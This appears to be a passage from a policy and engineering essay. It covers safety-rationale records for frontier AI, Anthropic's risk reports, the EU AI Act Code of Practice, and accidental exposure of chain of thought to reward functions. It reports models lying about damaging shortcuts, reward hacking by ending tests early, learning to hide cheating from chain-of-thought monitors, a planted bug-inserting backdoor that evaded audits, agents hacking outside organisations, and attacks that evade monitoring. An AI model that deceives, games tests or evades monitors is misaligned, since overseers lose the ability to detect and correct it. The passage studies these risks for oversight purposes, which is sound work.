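Much of the evidence is the same kind as before. For both models, Anthropic had a Claude model rate every training environment from 0 to 100 on how much it might encourage seeking power or influence. No environment scored above 18 for either model. In April, staff also reviewed every environment that scored above 5.

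When a developer writes down what a safety argument depends on, readers can see what happens when that condition weakens. In February, Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was probably safe partly because its predecessor had shown no warning signs in wide use. It added that this argument worked only if the earlier model was similar in training and "not dramatically less capable". In April, Anthropic gave the argument less weight for Mythos Preview because the step up to that model was larger than the steps between previous releases.

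Anthropic also gave the model's limited release as its reason for dropping two of the eight routes to harm it had considered in February: sabotage inside other AI companies and sabotage inside governments.

The February analysis also included harm from a model's "more innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, while the April one excludes "honest mistakes". Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview more widely than earlier models, often with less supervision, so an honest mistake could plausibly do more damage. There may be a good reason for this change of scope, but neither document includes one.

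Anthropic also became less confident. In February it ruled out dangerous, consistently pursued goals with "high but not perfect confidence". In April it was only moderately confident that Mythos Preview had no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk. It had also seen the model take damaging shortcuts around obstacles. In fewer than 0.0002% of its outputs, the model lied about these shortcuts or made them harder to notice.

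The overall rating changed only slightly, from "very low but not negligible" to "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic didn't explain in April where "very low" ends and "low" begins, so a reader couldn't have known how much more evidence of risk would raise the rating to "low". According to The Next Web, the company raised its rating for this kind of risk to "low" in August.

Anthropic's admission that it underestimated the risk of Mythos Preview may be the most useful passage for a team planning the next internal launch, because it shows that a model may pass a one-day review and still cause trouble afterwards. Before letting staff use the model widely, Anthropic held its first 24-hour review of a model's behaviour, and Mythos Preview passed. The company later acknowledged, "We were not aware of the level of risk that the model posed". Its monitoring of training had shown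 some behaviour loosely similar to the later trouble, but nobody knew how that would carry over to real use.

### Thirteen conditions

Anthropic's February report includes invalidation conditions, which most rationale records lack. It lists thirteen "load-bearing" claims and gives at least one example of what would undermine each. Several of these conditions are specific enough for anyone with the data to check. For example, the claim that many forms of monitoring make the model's behaviour visible would be in doubt if the company deployed a new model in a relevant setting where fewer than 25 technical staff had any meaningful view of what the model was doing.

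The April update has no such list. Anthropic wrote only that many findings could make the assessment inapplicable, and that it would probably redo the analysis for new training runs that might change the result. Nor did it go through the February conditions, although the update has information on several of them:

| What would undermine the February argument | What Anthropic reported in April |
|---|---|
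| A deliberately misaligned model gets past all the audit methods and could still cause one of the listed harms | The audit missed one such model, but Anthropic argued that it would not cause harm in the way staff currently use its models |
| A new model has at least five times as many reinforcement learning episodes, or gains from pretraining worth five times the computing power | The jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases, but the update gives neither figure |
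| A model scores above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether it can complete a secret task unnoticed | The score was about 3.8% when the model wrote long chains of thought, up from about 0% |
| No human expert routinely reviews the model's work in some critical area of safety research | People still review code, check important results and look over other work |

The third and fourth conditions look fine, and a reader can't check the second. The first is the most interesting. Anthropic had trained a model to start putting bugs into code once it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the company's audit missed this behaviour. Anthropic replied that nothing in its current internal use would trigger the behaviour, and that its monitoring did detect it.

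The reply is reasonable, and it may mean that the condition was not met, since the model also had to be able to cause one of the listed harms. But the reply appears in a passage about audit exercises that doesn't mention the condition. A reader without the February report open would not realise that Anthropic had named this kind of result two months earlier as a reason to doubt its argument.

Anthropic didn't strictly need to go through the list, because the conditions were meant to show when the February argument would stop applying to a new model, and Anthropic had written a new argument. Still, thirteen short answers would have taken little space and shown whether the new analysis had left anything out.

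The update contains some conditions that would invalidate its reasoning, but they are scattered through its sixty pages. The reply about the misaligned model depends on staff not adopting a new tool that changes how they use Claude. This condition appears in a passage about audit exercises, where an engineer introducing a new internal tool is unlikely to look for it. Some ways of attacking the monitoring system would mostly succeed if the model knew about them, and the best human attack in one exercise evaded it almost every time. Anthropic also relies on people checking the model's work, and expects them to do less of this as models become more reliable.

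### The update on six points

An engineer would want six things from any rationale record. The table shows which of them the April update provides, with a short quote from Anthropic as evidence for each result.

| What a reader would look for | Result | Anthropic's words |
|---|---|---|
| The question | Yes | "whether Claude Mythos Preview poses a significant risk" |
| Rejected options | For a few technical choices | "would elicit unrealistic overperformance" |
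| Criteria | Partly | "must attempt the harmful action, and the action must succeed" |
| Evidence for each criterion | Mostly | "Moderate Mitigating Factor" |
| Invalidation conditions | In general terms, with a few specific ones in the text | "many findings could render key parts of this assessment inapplicable" |
| The model version or training choice | The model, but not always the snapshot | "earlier versions of Mythos Preview" |

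Rejected options are documented better than the table suggests. Anthropic could have tested how well Mythos Preview can keep a secret when it tries by training it against a monitor that reads its chain of thought. It decided against this because it thought the training would make the model look better at keeping secrets than it was. It said it would prefer training that gives the model a hidden goal without mentioning that goal in the prompt. The objection and the alternative are in the same paragraph, where an evaluator considering the same method can find them.

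However, Anthropic did not compare alternatives for the larger choice of how widely its own staff should use the model. The system card has more detail on use outside the company. Anthropic wrote there that it had decided against general release largely because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. It also judged, with substantial uncertainty, that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would have remained low under general release. This is close to a row in a QOC diagram, with one rejected option and its results on two criteria, and anyone who later proposes wider access can see from it which objection to answer first.

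According to a footnote in the card, this decision did not stem from the Responsible Scaling Policy's requirements. Someone who read only the policy would therefore not learn the reason for Anthropic's most important choice about this model.

Anthropic also doesn't explain how its criteria add up to a "very low" risk overall. For each route to harm, it rated the factors that reduce the risk as weak or moderate. For a model secretly running a copy of itself on company computers, three of the four factors are weak and one is moderate. If a moderate factor later became weak, an engineer couldn't tell whether the conclusion still held. Feakins and colleagues found a similar lack of explanation in other safety arguments for AI.

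All the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, which Anthropic made before some of its most effective changes to training. This matters a great deal for judging the released model, but the update has no dates or labels for those versions. In the system card, by contrast, Anthropic says that every result comes from the final snapshot, with safeguards, unless it states otherwise.

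### How Anthropic records corrections

When Anthropic corrected the April update, it put a changelog at the front. The changelog lists the sections that changed and describes each change in a sentence or less, but it doesn't include the old wording. Anyone who wants to know exactly what changed has to find both versions and compare them.

One changelog entry describes an edit as a clarification of which future risks Anthropic had in mind. Anthropic originally wrote that it needed to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low, and that it had "an achievable path to doing so". In the revised version, it claims a path only "to significant improvement", and only for the kinds of failure it had already identified in this model. The edit does clarify which risks Anthropic meant, but the changelog doesn't mention that it also replaces a belief that the company could keep risks low with a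 belief that it could make things better.

Another entry is the correction about the training monitor, where the tests had covered only one key component. Anthropic also originally wrote that it used a "diverse set" of reward hacks, which are tricks that earn reward without properly doing the task, but the corrected text no longer calls the set diverse. In both versions, Anthropic concludes that the monitoring gives "strong (though not perfect) observability".

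The conclusion may well be right, since the component Anthropic tested could be the part that matters most. But Kelly and McDermid recommend writing down, in this situation, why a change has no impact. Without that explanation, a reader can't tell whether somebody reconsidered the conclusion or left it alone.

System card changelogs list typing errors alongside changes that affect safety, so readers have to search for the safety changes. In the changelog for Mythos Preview, Anthropic noted that it had removed a quotation that actually came from Opus 4.6. The June changelog for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 included a switch to American spelling. In the same list, Anthropic also noted that the card had originally described an initial version of its safeguards on developing advanced language models. It then edited other passages to fit the newer safeguards, for instance to make clear that they were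 no longer different in nature from Fable 5's other protections.

### Judgements that depend on earlier ones

Anthropic releases models too often to write a sixty-page argument for each, so the July card for Claude Opus 5 relies on a comparison with Fable 5. Anthropic had already judged that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, and it reasoned that Opus 5 was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying behaviour. In June, Anthropic similarly noted that Claude Sonnet 5 did not go beyond what its more capable models could do.

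This saves a lot of work and is probably sound for a weaker model. But if somebody finds a fault in the assessment of Fable 5, the Opus 5 assessment and any later one that cites it will also need review. Three weeks after the Opus 5 card came out, Anthropic published its August risk report with the higher rating for misalignment. The two ratings may be consistent, because the August one covers the whole company, including a model it has no plans to release. A customer who had only the Opus 5 card would not know that the ratings differed.

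### What outside reviewers found

In 2026, METR reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Opus 4.6, with access to material omitted from the public versions. The first was a separate report on sabotage, and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in some places.

The second was the section of the February risk report on automated research, where Anthropic had rated the risk as very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating. METR was judging the argument, so the risk could still have been very low. Anthropic was in an awkward position because it was relying on the model's limits just as its tests were becoming less able to demonstrate them.

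METR's way of handling revisions would also suit the developers. METR published an original and an updated review of the automated research section, each with an appendix on the differences. METR (2026) recommended the original because it covers the report as METR first received it. METR (2026) also promised another review if Anthropic's public revision contained anything that materially affected its opinions. Readers can therefore see what METR thought at each stage and what would make it reconsider.

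The rating itself is harder to follow. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the later report, says the risk from automated research stayed at "low", with noticeably less conviction. That suggests Anthropic had already raised it from "very low" sometime after February, although the blogger may have misremembered the earlier rating.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to assess how transparent and verifiable they are. A card can have both qualities without being a rationale record, because a developer could report every test in a form that outsiders can verify and still leave out the options it rejected.

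### What stays inside the company

None of these documents shows how good Anthropic's internal records are. Anthropic redacted parts of the April update, mostly to protect intellectual property, and makes the full text available to its technical staff. The missing comparison of options for internal use and thirteen answers to the February conditions could be in memos that no outsider has seen.

Anthropic also removed the detailed description of its monitoring system's weak points so that future models could not find them through a search or learn them in training, a reason for secrecy that nuclear plant owners don't have. An engineer who wants to change the monitoring needs that description more than almost anything else in the record. But if a company let its coding agents check changes against the full record, it would also be showing them how to avoid being caught by the monitoring.

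## What do the EU and US rules require developers to record and recheck?

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation that providers of general-purpose AI models must keep, which must cover the "key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and what the model is "designed to optimise for". Providers can withhold their full reasons from the public, but they must show this documentation to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, if it asks.

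The engineer's line of configuration arguably falls under this duty, because what a reward function may read affects what the model learns to optimise. But the annex doesn't define which choices are "key", and how much detail a company must give depends on the model's size and risk. The annex covers assumptions, which many records leave out, but it doesn't cover rejected alternatives. A company could probably comply with a short paragraph for each major choice.

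The Act sets further duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It gives little detail on how to assess such risks, so in July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code written by independent experts. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by one of these experts, reproduces the full text.

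According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, companies have a reason to sign the Code because regulators will presume that those following it comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork and legal uncertainty. Under the Code's own terms, however, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that don't sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

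### The reasons a signatory must give

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires two main documents. The Framework is a company-wide policy for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. For the main risks, it must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The Model Report applies that policy to a particular model.

CSET points out that setting the tiers in advance stops a company from adjusting its risk tolerance just before a launch. The company can still revise the Framework, but under Measure 1.3 it must add a changelog describing how and why it did so, with a version number and a date.

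Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report to justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. The report must also give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, and describe how the company decided to go ahead with the model, including any part that outsiders played. Signatories must therefore send the AI Office a list of invalidation conditions, which Anthropic included in one of its published arguments but not in the next.

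The company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions except where national security law requires them. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit most of the report up to 15 business days late, but it must still submit the Measure 7.2 material on time.

Measure 7.5 of the Code requires the report to cover developments that change the overall risk, and one of its examples is a chain of thought that has become harder for people to read.

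### When a company must look again

Under Measure 7.6, a company must update the Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The examples include:

- one of the listed conditions has come true;
- the model's abilities or behaviour have changed materially, for instance through further post-training or new tools;
- people are using the model in materially different ways;
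- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one;
- new findings cast doubt on the tests.

If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish the update and the risk assessment behind it before releasing the change. Otherwise, it has a "reasonable" time. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

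These duties also cover later versions of a model. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) quotes Commission guidelines under which everything a developer builds from one large pretraining run counts as the same model. A company that further trains a year-old model must therefore revisit the existing justification. A model from a new pretraining run gets a new report. The company must describe how the new model's training differs from that of its other models, but the Code does not require it to recheck the conditions listed for the previous one.

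Suppose a company sells a model for office work in the EU. In its Model Report, the company argues that the risk of losing control of the model is acceptable because a person checks the model's work at least every 30 minutes and a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought catches 95% of planted sabotage attempts. The company lists two conditions that would undermine this argument: the monitor's catch rate falls below 90%, or a reward function gains access to the chain of thought. In March, the company trains the model further on long tasks and adds a tool that lets it work overnight.

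1. **Is an update due?** Yes. The company has added training and a tool, and the half-hourly checks will stop. Since it is making the change deliberately, it must finish the update before customers get the new version.
2. **Reassess the risks.** The company can reuse earlier results that still apply, perhaps including its biological-weapons tests. The monitor now catches only 84% of the planted attempts, so one of the listed conditions has come true.
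3. **Decide whether to proceed.** Measure 4.2 allows this only if the risks are acceptable. The company improves the monitor, which then catches 93%, limits unattended work to two hours, and repeats the assessment.
4. **Record the change.** The changelog says that the company replaced the 30-minute limit to allow longer tasks, and that it improved the monitor after its score fell to 84%.
5. **Tell the AI Office.** The company has five business days from the point at which its own managers approve the updated report.

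This is quite close to the four-step check for a design rationale record, and a team that later wants to raise the two-hour limit would find the reason for the limit.

Suppose that in the same round of training, an engineer lets the reward function read the chain of thought in a few environments. The engineer has never seen the Model Report, and nobody else notices the change. The monitor still scores 93%, because the planted attempts are too obvious to reveal the damage. The company completes all five steps in good faith and sends its report to the AI Office, although the second condition in the report has already been met.

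The company may not have broken Measure 7.6, since it had no reason to believe anything was wrong. The Code does require continuous risk assessment, which might eventually reveal the mistake. But it doesn't require the company to link the condition to the code that could violate it, or to show the condition to the people who edit that code.

METR's example framework ties testing more closely to the engineers' work, with lighter tests after each phase of post-training, before new teams get access to the model, and before the model gets new tools. A company could also check the listed conditions at these points. METR wrote the framework to illustrate the legal requirements and doesn't claim that it would make the risks acceptable.

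### What the EU rules leave out

Annex XI and the Code together cover some parts of a rationale record much better than others:

| What an engineer would look for | What the EU rules require |
|---|---|
| The design question | Documentation of "key" choices, which the developer selects |
| Rejected options | Nothing specific |
| Criteria | Risk tiers or other criteria that the developer sets and justifies |
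| Evidence | All relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant test |
| Invalidation conditions | Those that are reasonably foreseeable |
| The model version or training choice | A description of each version, with no link between the reasons and the code |

Leaving out the rejected options makes some sense for a regulator, because the AI Office has to judge whether a model's risk is acceptable and can do that without knowing what else the company considered. As with safety cases, the omission matters more to whoever has to repair the justification later.

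It can also hide that the company made a choice at all. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's tests of dangerous abilities in GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused tasks it might have been able to do, and OpenAI counted those refusals as successes. Martino Lena considers this choice defensible but notes that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a purely technical step.

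The way a company scores refusals can change a model's risk tier. Suppose a model completes 55 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 25 and refuses 20. It scores 75% if refusals count as successes and 55% if they count as failures. If the company's risk tier starts at 70%, the model reaches it only when refusals count as successes. A new evaluation team that didn't know the reason for this rule could change it and move the model below the tier without making it any safer.

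Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points in a model's lifecycle where developers have to make such judgements, so that each developer would have to state its decision and the principles behind it. The list would work rather like a shared set of questions in QOC, and the AI Office could compare the answers. But a list general enough for every company would probably leave out decisions as specific as one setting in one reward function.

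The developer also judges whether a change is material. In the March example, the company could have decided that the new training changed too little to undermine the justification. An American nuclear operator that reached a similar conclusion would have to write down its reasons. The Code requires signatories to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but it is unclear whether a decision not to update the report counts as one.

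Under Measure 10.1, the company can keep its notes on these decisions in different places and compile them if the AI Office asks. This saves effort, but an engineer who wants to check a change needs the compiled notes even if the AI Office hasn't asked for them.

The public sees much less than the AI Office does. Signatories have to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive details. CSET criticises this because it limits outside scrutiny. But it also lets a company explain the weak points of its monitoring to the AI Office without publishing them where a future model could read them.

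### Models that rely on another model's assessment

The Code has lighter requirements for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk. The reference model must have been through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Code came out. The company must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

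The new model must then meet three conditions. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. The model must score no higher than the reference model on suitable benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and minor gains that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference in abilities, behaviour or safeguards that would foreseeably make the risk materially greater.

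Suppose the office-work company releases a smaller model. The original scored 62% on a general benchmark and 41% on a hacking benchmark, while the small one scores 55% and 40%. If the other conditions hold, the company can skip outside testing for hacking risk. If they hold for every systemic risk it has identified, it can also skip the six-monthly updates. It still has to write a Model Report and justify the comparison in it.

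The exemption saves repeated work, but capability benchmarks wouldn't show whether training had taught the small model to tidy up its chain of thought. The third condition covers differences in behaviour, but only those the company knows about. The rule for older reference models is also lenient. Claude Opus 4 was on the market before the Code was published, so it could pass that part of the test without a full assessment, even though its training had exposed its chain of thought. Anthropic would have to decide whether the exposure was a reason to doubt the model's safety.

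The Code has a clear rule for tracing a later fault in one safety justification to another that relies on it, which Anthropic's published comparisons between models lack. If a reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another one or complete the work it skipped for the model that relied on it. But the Code doesn't require the company to withdraw that model during those six months.

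### California and New York

California and New York have passed their own frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. According to METR, SB 53 covers a large developer's "frontier AI framework", which describes, among other things, how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. METR's example combines this framework with the EU requirements in one document, so a company may not need a separate framework for each.

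A framework describes a company's general approach, so it could remain accurate even if an engineer changed the inputs to a reward function and weakened the safety justification for a particular model. The EU's Model Report is more useful for checking such changes because it contains the argument for a specific model.

### Enforcement so far

Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU Code, according to the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta said in 2025 that it would not sign.

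The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, which will now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025 as planned, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 must comply by August 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

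The AI Office can now demand documents, test models itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) lists the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions and use these powers if the discussions aren't enough. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) also announced a secure channel for whistleblowers. An engineer who knew that a listed condition had been met but couldn't get anyone at the company to act could use the channel to report a possible violation.

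On 24 August 2026, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient.

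Several such incidents began in tests, and *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. The Code covers risks during development, but a Model Report isn't due until a model goes on the market, so a new model still in testing may have no written justification to check.

By November the Commission wanted more information from developers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises its questions, which included how OpenAI and Anthropic had changed their risk assessments and safety practices after the incidents, and covered reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. An updated Model Report should answer much of this, since serious incidents are among the grounds for an update and the changelog must explain how and why the report changed. The Commission may have received no such updates, found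 them inadequate, or wanted more detail. Outsiders can't tell which, because the AI Office must keep companies' confidential information secret.

The same newsletter covers an open letter in which three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including the results of safety tests. In the March example, a regulator that repeated the monitor test would have got the same reassuring 93%, and would have had to look at the training code to find the mistake.

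## Would such records have caught training changes that undermined earlier safety reasons?

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made much the same mistake as the engineer in that example. Both meant to keep chains of thought out of their reward functions but let some in by accident. An April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o failed differently. It made the model flatter users, and nobody had connected any of the update's changes with flattery. Good records would have helped in both situations, but they wouldn't have revealed the exposed chains of thought or shown that the update would cause flattery.

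### Why developers leave the chain of thought alone

A model's chain of thought often reveals that it is cheating, so developers might try to stop the cheating by penalising chains of thought that reveal it. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. One of the company's reasoning models had found two ways to pass coding tests without doing the work. It either ended the program before all the tests had run or raised an error that skipped them. The researchers used GPT-4o to monitor for cheating. It caught 95% of these tricks when it could read the chain of thought as well as the model's actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions and the final output.

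Baker and colleagues then trained a less advanced model with a penalty whenever the monitor found signs of cheating in its chain of thought. At first this worked well, and the model became more capable while cheating no more than a model without the penalty. With further training, it learned to keep its chain of thought innocent-looking and carried on cheating. They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", a somewhat weaker or more expensive model in return for a chain of thought that still reveals misbehaviour.

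An engineer who ran only a short trial would therefore see good results and might recommend the change. Other people will also have good reasons to change the notes. A company that wants to show them to users has to keep dangerous instructions out of them, and shorter notes cost less to produce. Anyone arguing against such a proposal needs the long-run result, and a rationale record is a sensible place to keep it.

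### What the two companies disclosed

Anthropic's earliest known case, Claude Opus 4, came from unclear priorities, not a code fault. When METR reviewed the company's argument about that model in 2025, it asked how much training pressure could have affected the chain of thought. Its questions helped Anthropic notice that its staff had misunderstood each other. In December 2025, Anthropic added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card to clarify that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The practice was therefore in writing before the company reported its next two errors.

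In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported that a technical error had let the chain of thought affect the reward signal in fewer than 0.01% of training episodes. These episodes came disproportionately late in training, and in all of them a simulated user asked for a long report on a misuse-related topic.

Anthropic disclosed the larger error in April, when it reported the figure of about 8% for Claude Mythos Preview. The error affected tasks that involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, though Anthropic gave no figures for them. So the February card described a tiny leak in Opus 4.6 but not this one, presumably because nobody had found it yet.

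In some of the affected environments, a preference model (one trained to predict which answers people will like) could read the notes, and it might well give a lower score for an ugly thought. A program that only checks whether a spreadsheet has the right total would presumably ignore it. The share of episodes exposed is therefore a poor guide to how much harm the error did.

In its response to Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' chains of thought out of training. OpenAI then disclosed in May 2026 that some of its graders, language models that score another model's attempts, had been given the chains of thought. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI found the problem after it built a system to detect such exposure automatically and ran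 it on past training.

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* describes how OpenAI looked for damage. OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could see the chain of thought with those of graders that couldn't, and found no difference it could easily measure. It also tested how much a monitor can learn from a model's chain of thought, using a test of the kind introduced in its *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). The result stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. As a further check, OpenAI repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant, but not for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also cited experiments in which deliberate pressure on chains of thought had failed to change various properties of them. All but one of these experiments used more affected samples than any of the released models had.

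OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects, and Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer said the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader lowered the score only then, this would happen in 1.5% × 0.1% of all attempts, or 15 in every million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) Neither of OpenAI's main checks would detect such a small effect, but frontier training runs are so large that it might still teach the model to stop mentioning the wish. The reviewer put the chance that training had suppressed something of this kind at perhaps 3%, and pointed out that the published evidence wouldn't convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of reporting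 selectively.

### Testing a record of the rule

A QOC record for this setting might look like this:

| What may the reward function read? | Keeps the chain of thought useful for monitoring | Helps catch cheating during training |
|---|---|---|
| Final output only | + | − |
| Output and actions | + | + |
| Output, actions and chain of thought | − | + |

The team chooses "output and actions". The two plus signs in the last column don't show that the monitor in the OpenAI experiment caught far more cheating when it could read the notes, so the record should include those figures. It should also warn that the last option looks good in a short trial but not in a long one. The first criterion should be a required minimum that can't be traded for better scores on the others.

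This record would work well if somebody openly proposed a change, such as letting the grader read a summary of the chain of thought. It might have helped even more with Claude Opus 4, because a team can't fill in the table without deciding whether to protect the chain of thought.

The record would not have prevented the two technical errors. The usual check begins when somebody knows that a component has changed and looks for the decisions linked to it, but here nobody had decided to change anything. The people who built the faulty environments presumably thought they were following the rule, and they would have agreed with the record if they had read it. A marker beside the original setting, of the kind SEURAT provides, wouldn't have helped someone writing a new environment in a different file. The training run no longer matched its documents, much as the Millstone plant no longer matched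 its safety report, and the only way to find that out is to inspect the run.

### How many episodes would an auditor have to read?

Redwood Research suggested a low-effort inspection in which a person reads 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function received and looks for chains of thought. If a share p of episodes is faulty, the chance that all 100 samples are clean is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. For Mythos Preview, p is 0.08, so the chance is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 0.02%. The table applies the same formula to the other disclosures, including the later estimate for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

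| Error | Share of episodes exposed | Chance that 100 random episodes miss it | Episodes needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | About 8% | 0.02% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | 6% or less | 110 or fewer |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 22% | 199 |
| Opus 4.6, the smaller error | Under 0.01% | More than 99% | About 30,000 or more |

An auditor would almost certainly have found the Mythos Preview error in an afternoon of reading. If the error was about as common in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, an afternoon spent on either model would have been enough to find it before it reached Mythos Preview. Redwood Research estimated that this would have taken a few person-hours. The auditor has to know what to look for, though, and the record helps because it gives the rule and the reason a stray paragraph of reasoning matters.

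The smaller error is easier to find by sampling every environment than by reading random episodes. Suppose a company has 1,000 environments, and a single faulty one produces one episode in 10,000. A hundred random episodes will almost always miss it. A script that takes one episode from every environment is certain to find the fault, provided the faulty environment exposes the notes every time. Redwood Research also suggested focusing some of the reading on the most influential parts of training, such as the end, where the Opus 4.6 error was most common.

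A program can do most of this work. Redwood Research proposed altering only the chain of thought in randomly chosen attempts and checking whether the score changes. A language-model grader may score the same attempt slightly differently each time, so the program has to compare any change with that normal variation.

The alteration test measures whether the chain of thought influences the grader, so it could miss a grader that receives the chain of thought but seldom reacts to it. That possibility still worried the reviewer of OpenAI's disclosure. A simpler test for access would be to plant an unusual string in the chain of thought and search for it in the reward function's input. This would fail if another model summarised the chain of thought first, so a careful company would run both tests. Redwood Research estimated that a process for catching faulty environments fairly reliably, before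 they are used in training, would take a couple of person-weeks.

The check needs a more precise rule than "don't train on the chain of thought". Mythos Preview's training had a second exception besides the error. Anthropic used transcripts from earlier models as training examples, and filters that could read chains of thought had screened some of them. A strict check would flag this every time. An engineer deciding whether to silence the alarm would want to know why the filters were acceptable when reward functions were not, but the public version of Anthropic's update doesn't explain this.

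### What depended on the rule

The record becomes much more useful once somebody has found an error of this kind, because the next task is to work out which safety claims the error affects. For Mythos Preview, it affected fewer claims than one might expect. Anthropic wrote that it had "little confidence" in any frontier model to describe its reasoning completely, and that reading the notes was not a reliable way to detect harmful intentions in general. It relied on the weaker claim that a complicated covert plan would probably leave a trace in the notes.

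It had some evidence for this that didn't depend on the rule. When researchers replaced the model's notes with a paraphrase, it solved mathematics problems just as well, so it probably wasn't hiding a code in its choice of words. However, a model that simply left a subject out of its notes would also pass this test. If the records had linked the rule to the claims, and the claims to their evidence, a reviewer could have seen quite quickly that the error weakened part of the argument but left most of it unaffected. A company that can't tell how much an error affects may ignore it or stop work unnecessarily.

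METR had already questioned a similar claim about Claude Opus 4. It thought a model might be able to hide misaligned goals because it didn't need to write them down, especially if training had put pressure on its chain of thought. METR still judged the risk low. If Anthropic kept that objection next to the claim, a reviewer would immediately know which part of the argument an exposed chain of thought weakens.

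The records would probably not have linked the error to some of its effects, such as those on later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, which learned from transcripts of still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A habit of leaving things out can therefore persist long after developers fix the training environment that produced it.

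Such records could also affect how people interpret old test results. In SHADE-Arena, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned its secret task in its notes 74% of the time, and Opus 4.6 only 26%. In February, Anthropic suggested that the newer models might mention the task less often because of the inherited transcripts, or because they tend to do some of their thinking in the visible answer. The larger training error, which Anthropic disclosed two months later, is another possible cause. Unless somebody had linked that test result to the rule, nobody would have had a reason to revisit the explanation.

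The accidents may not be the main problem. A Redwood Research staff member guessed that Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's largely because of Anthropic's training, but mostly for reasons other than the accidents. If a model does some of its thinking in its answer, which training does score, what it learns there can also change how it writes its notes. A company could therefore fully obey the rule against letting the reward function read the notes and still fail the criterion behind it, which is that monitors can learn enough from them. It has to test for both.

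### The GPT-4o update

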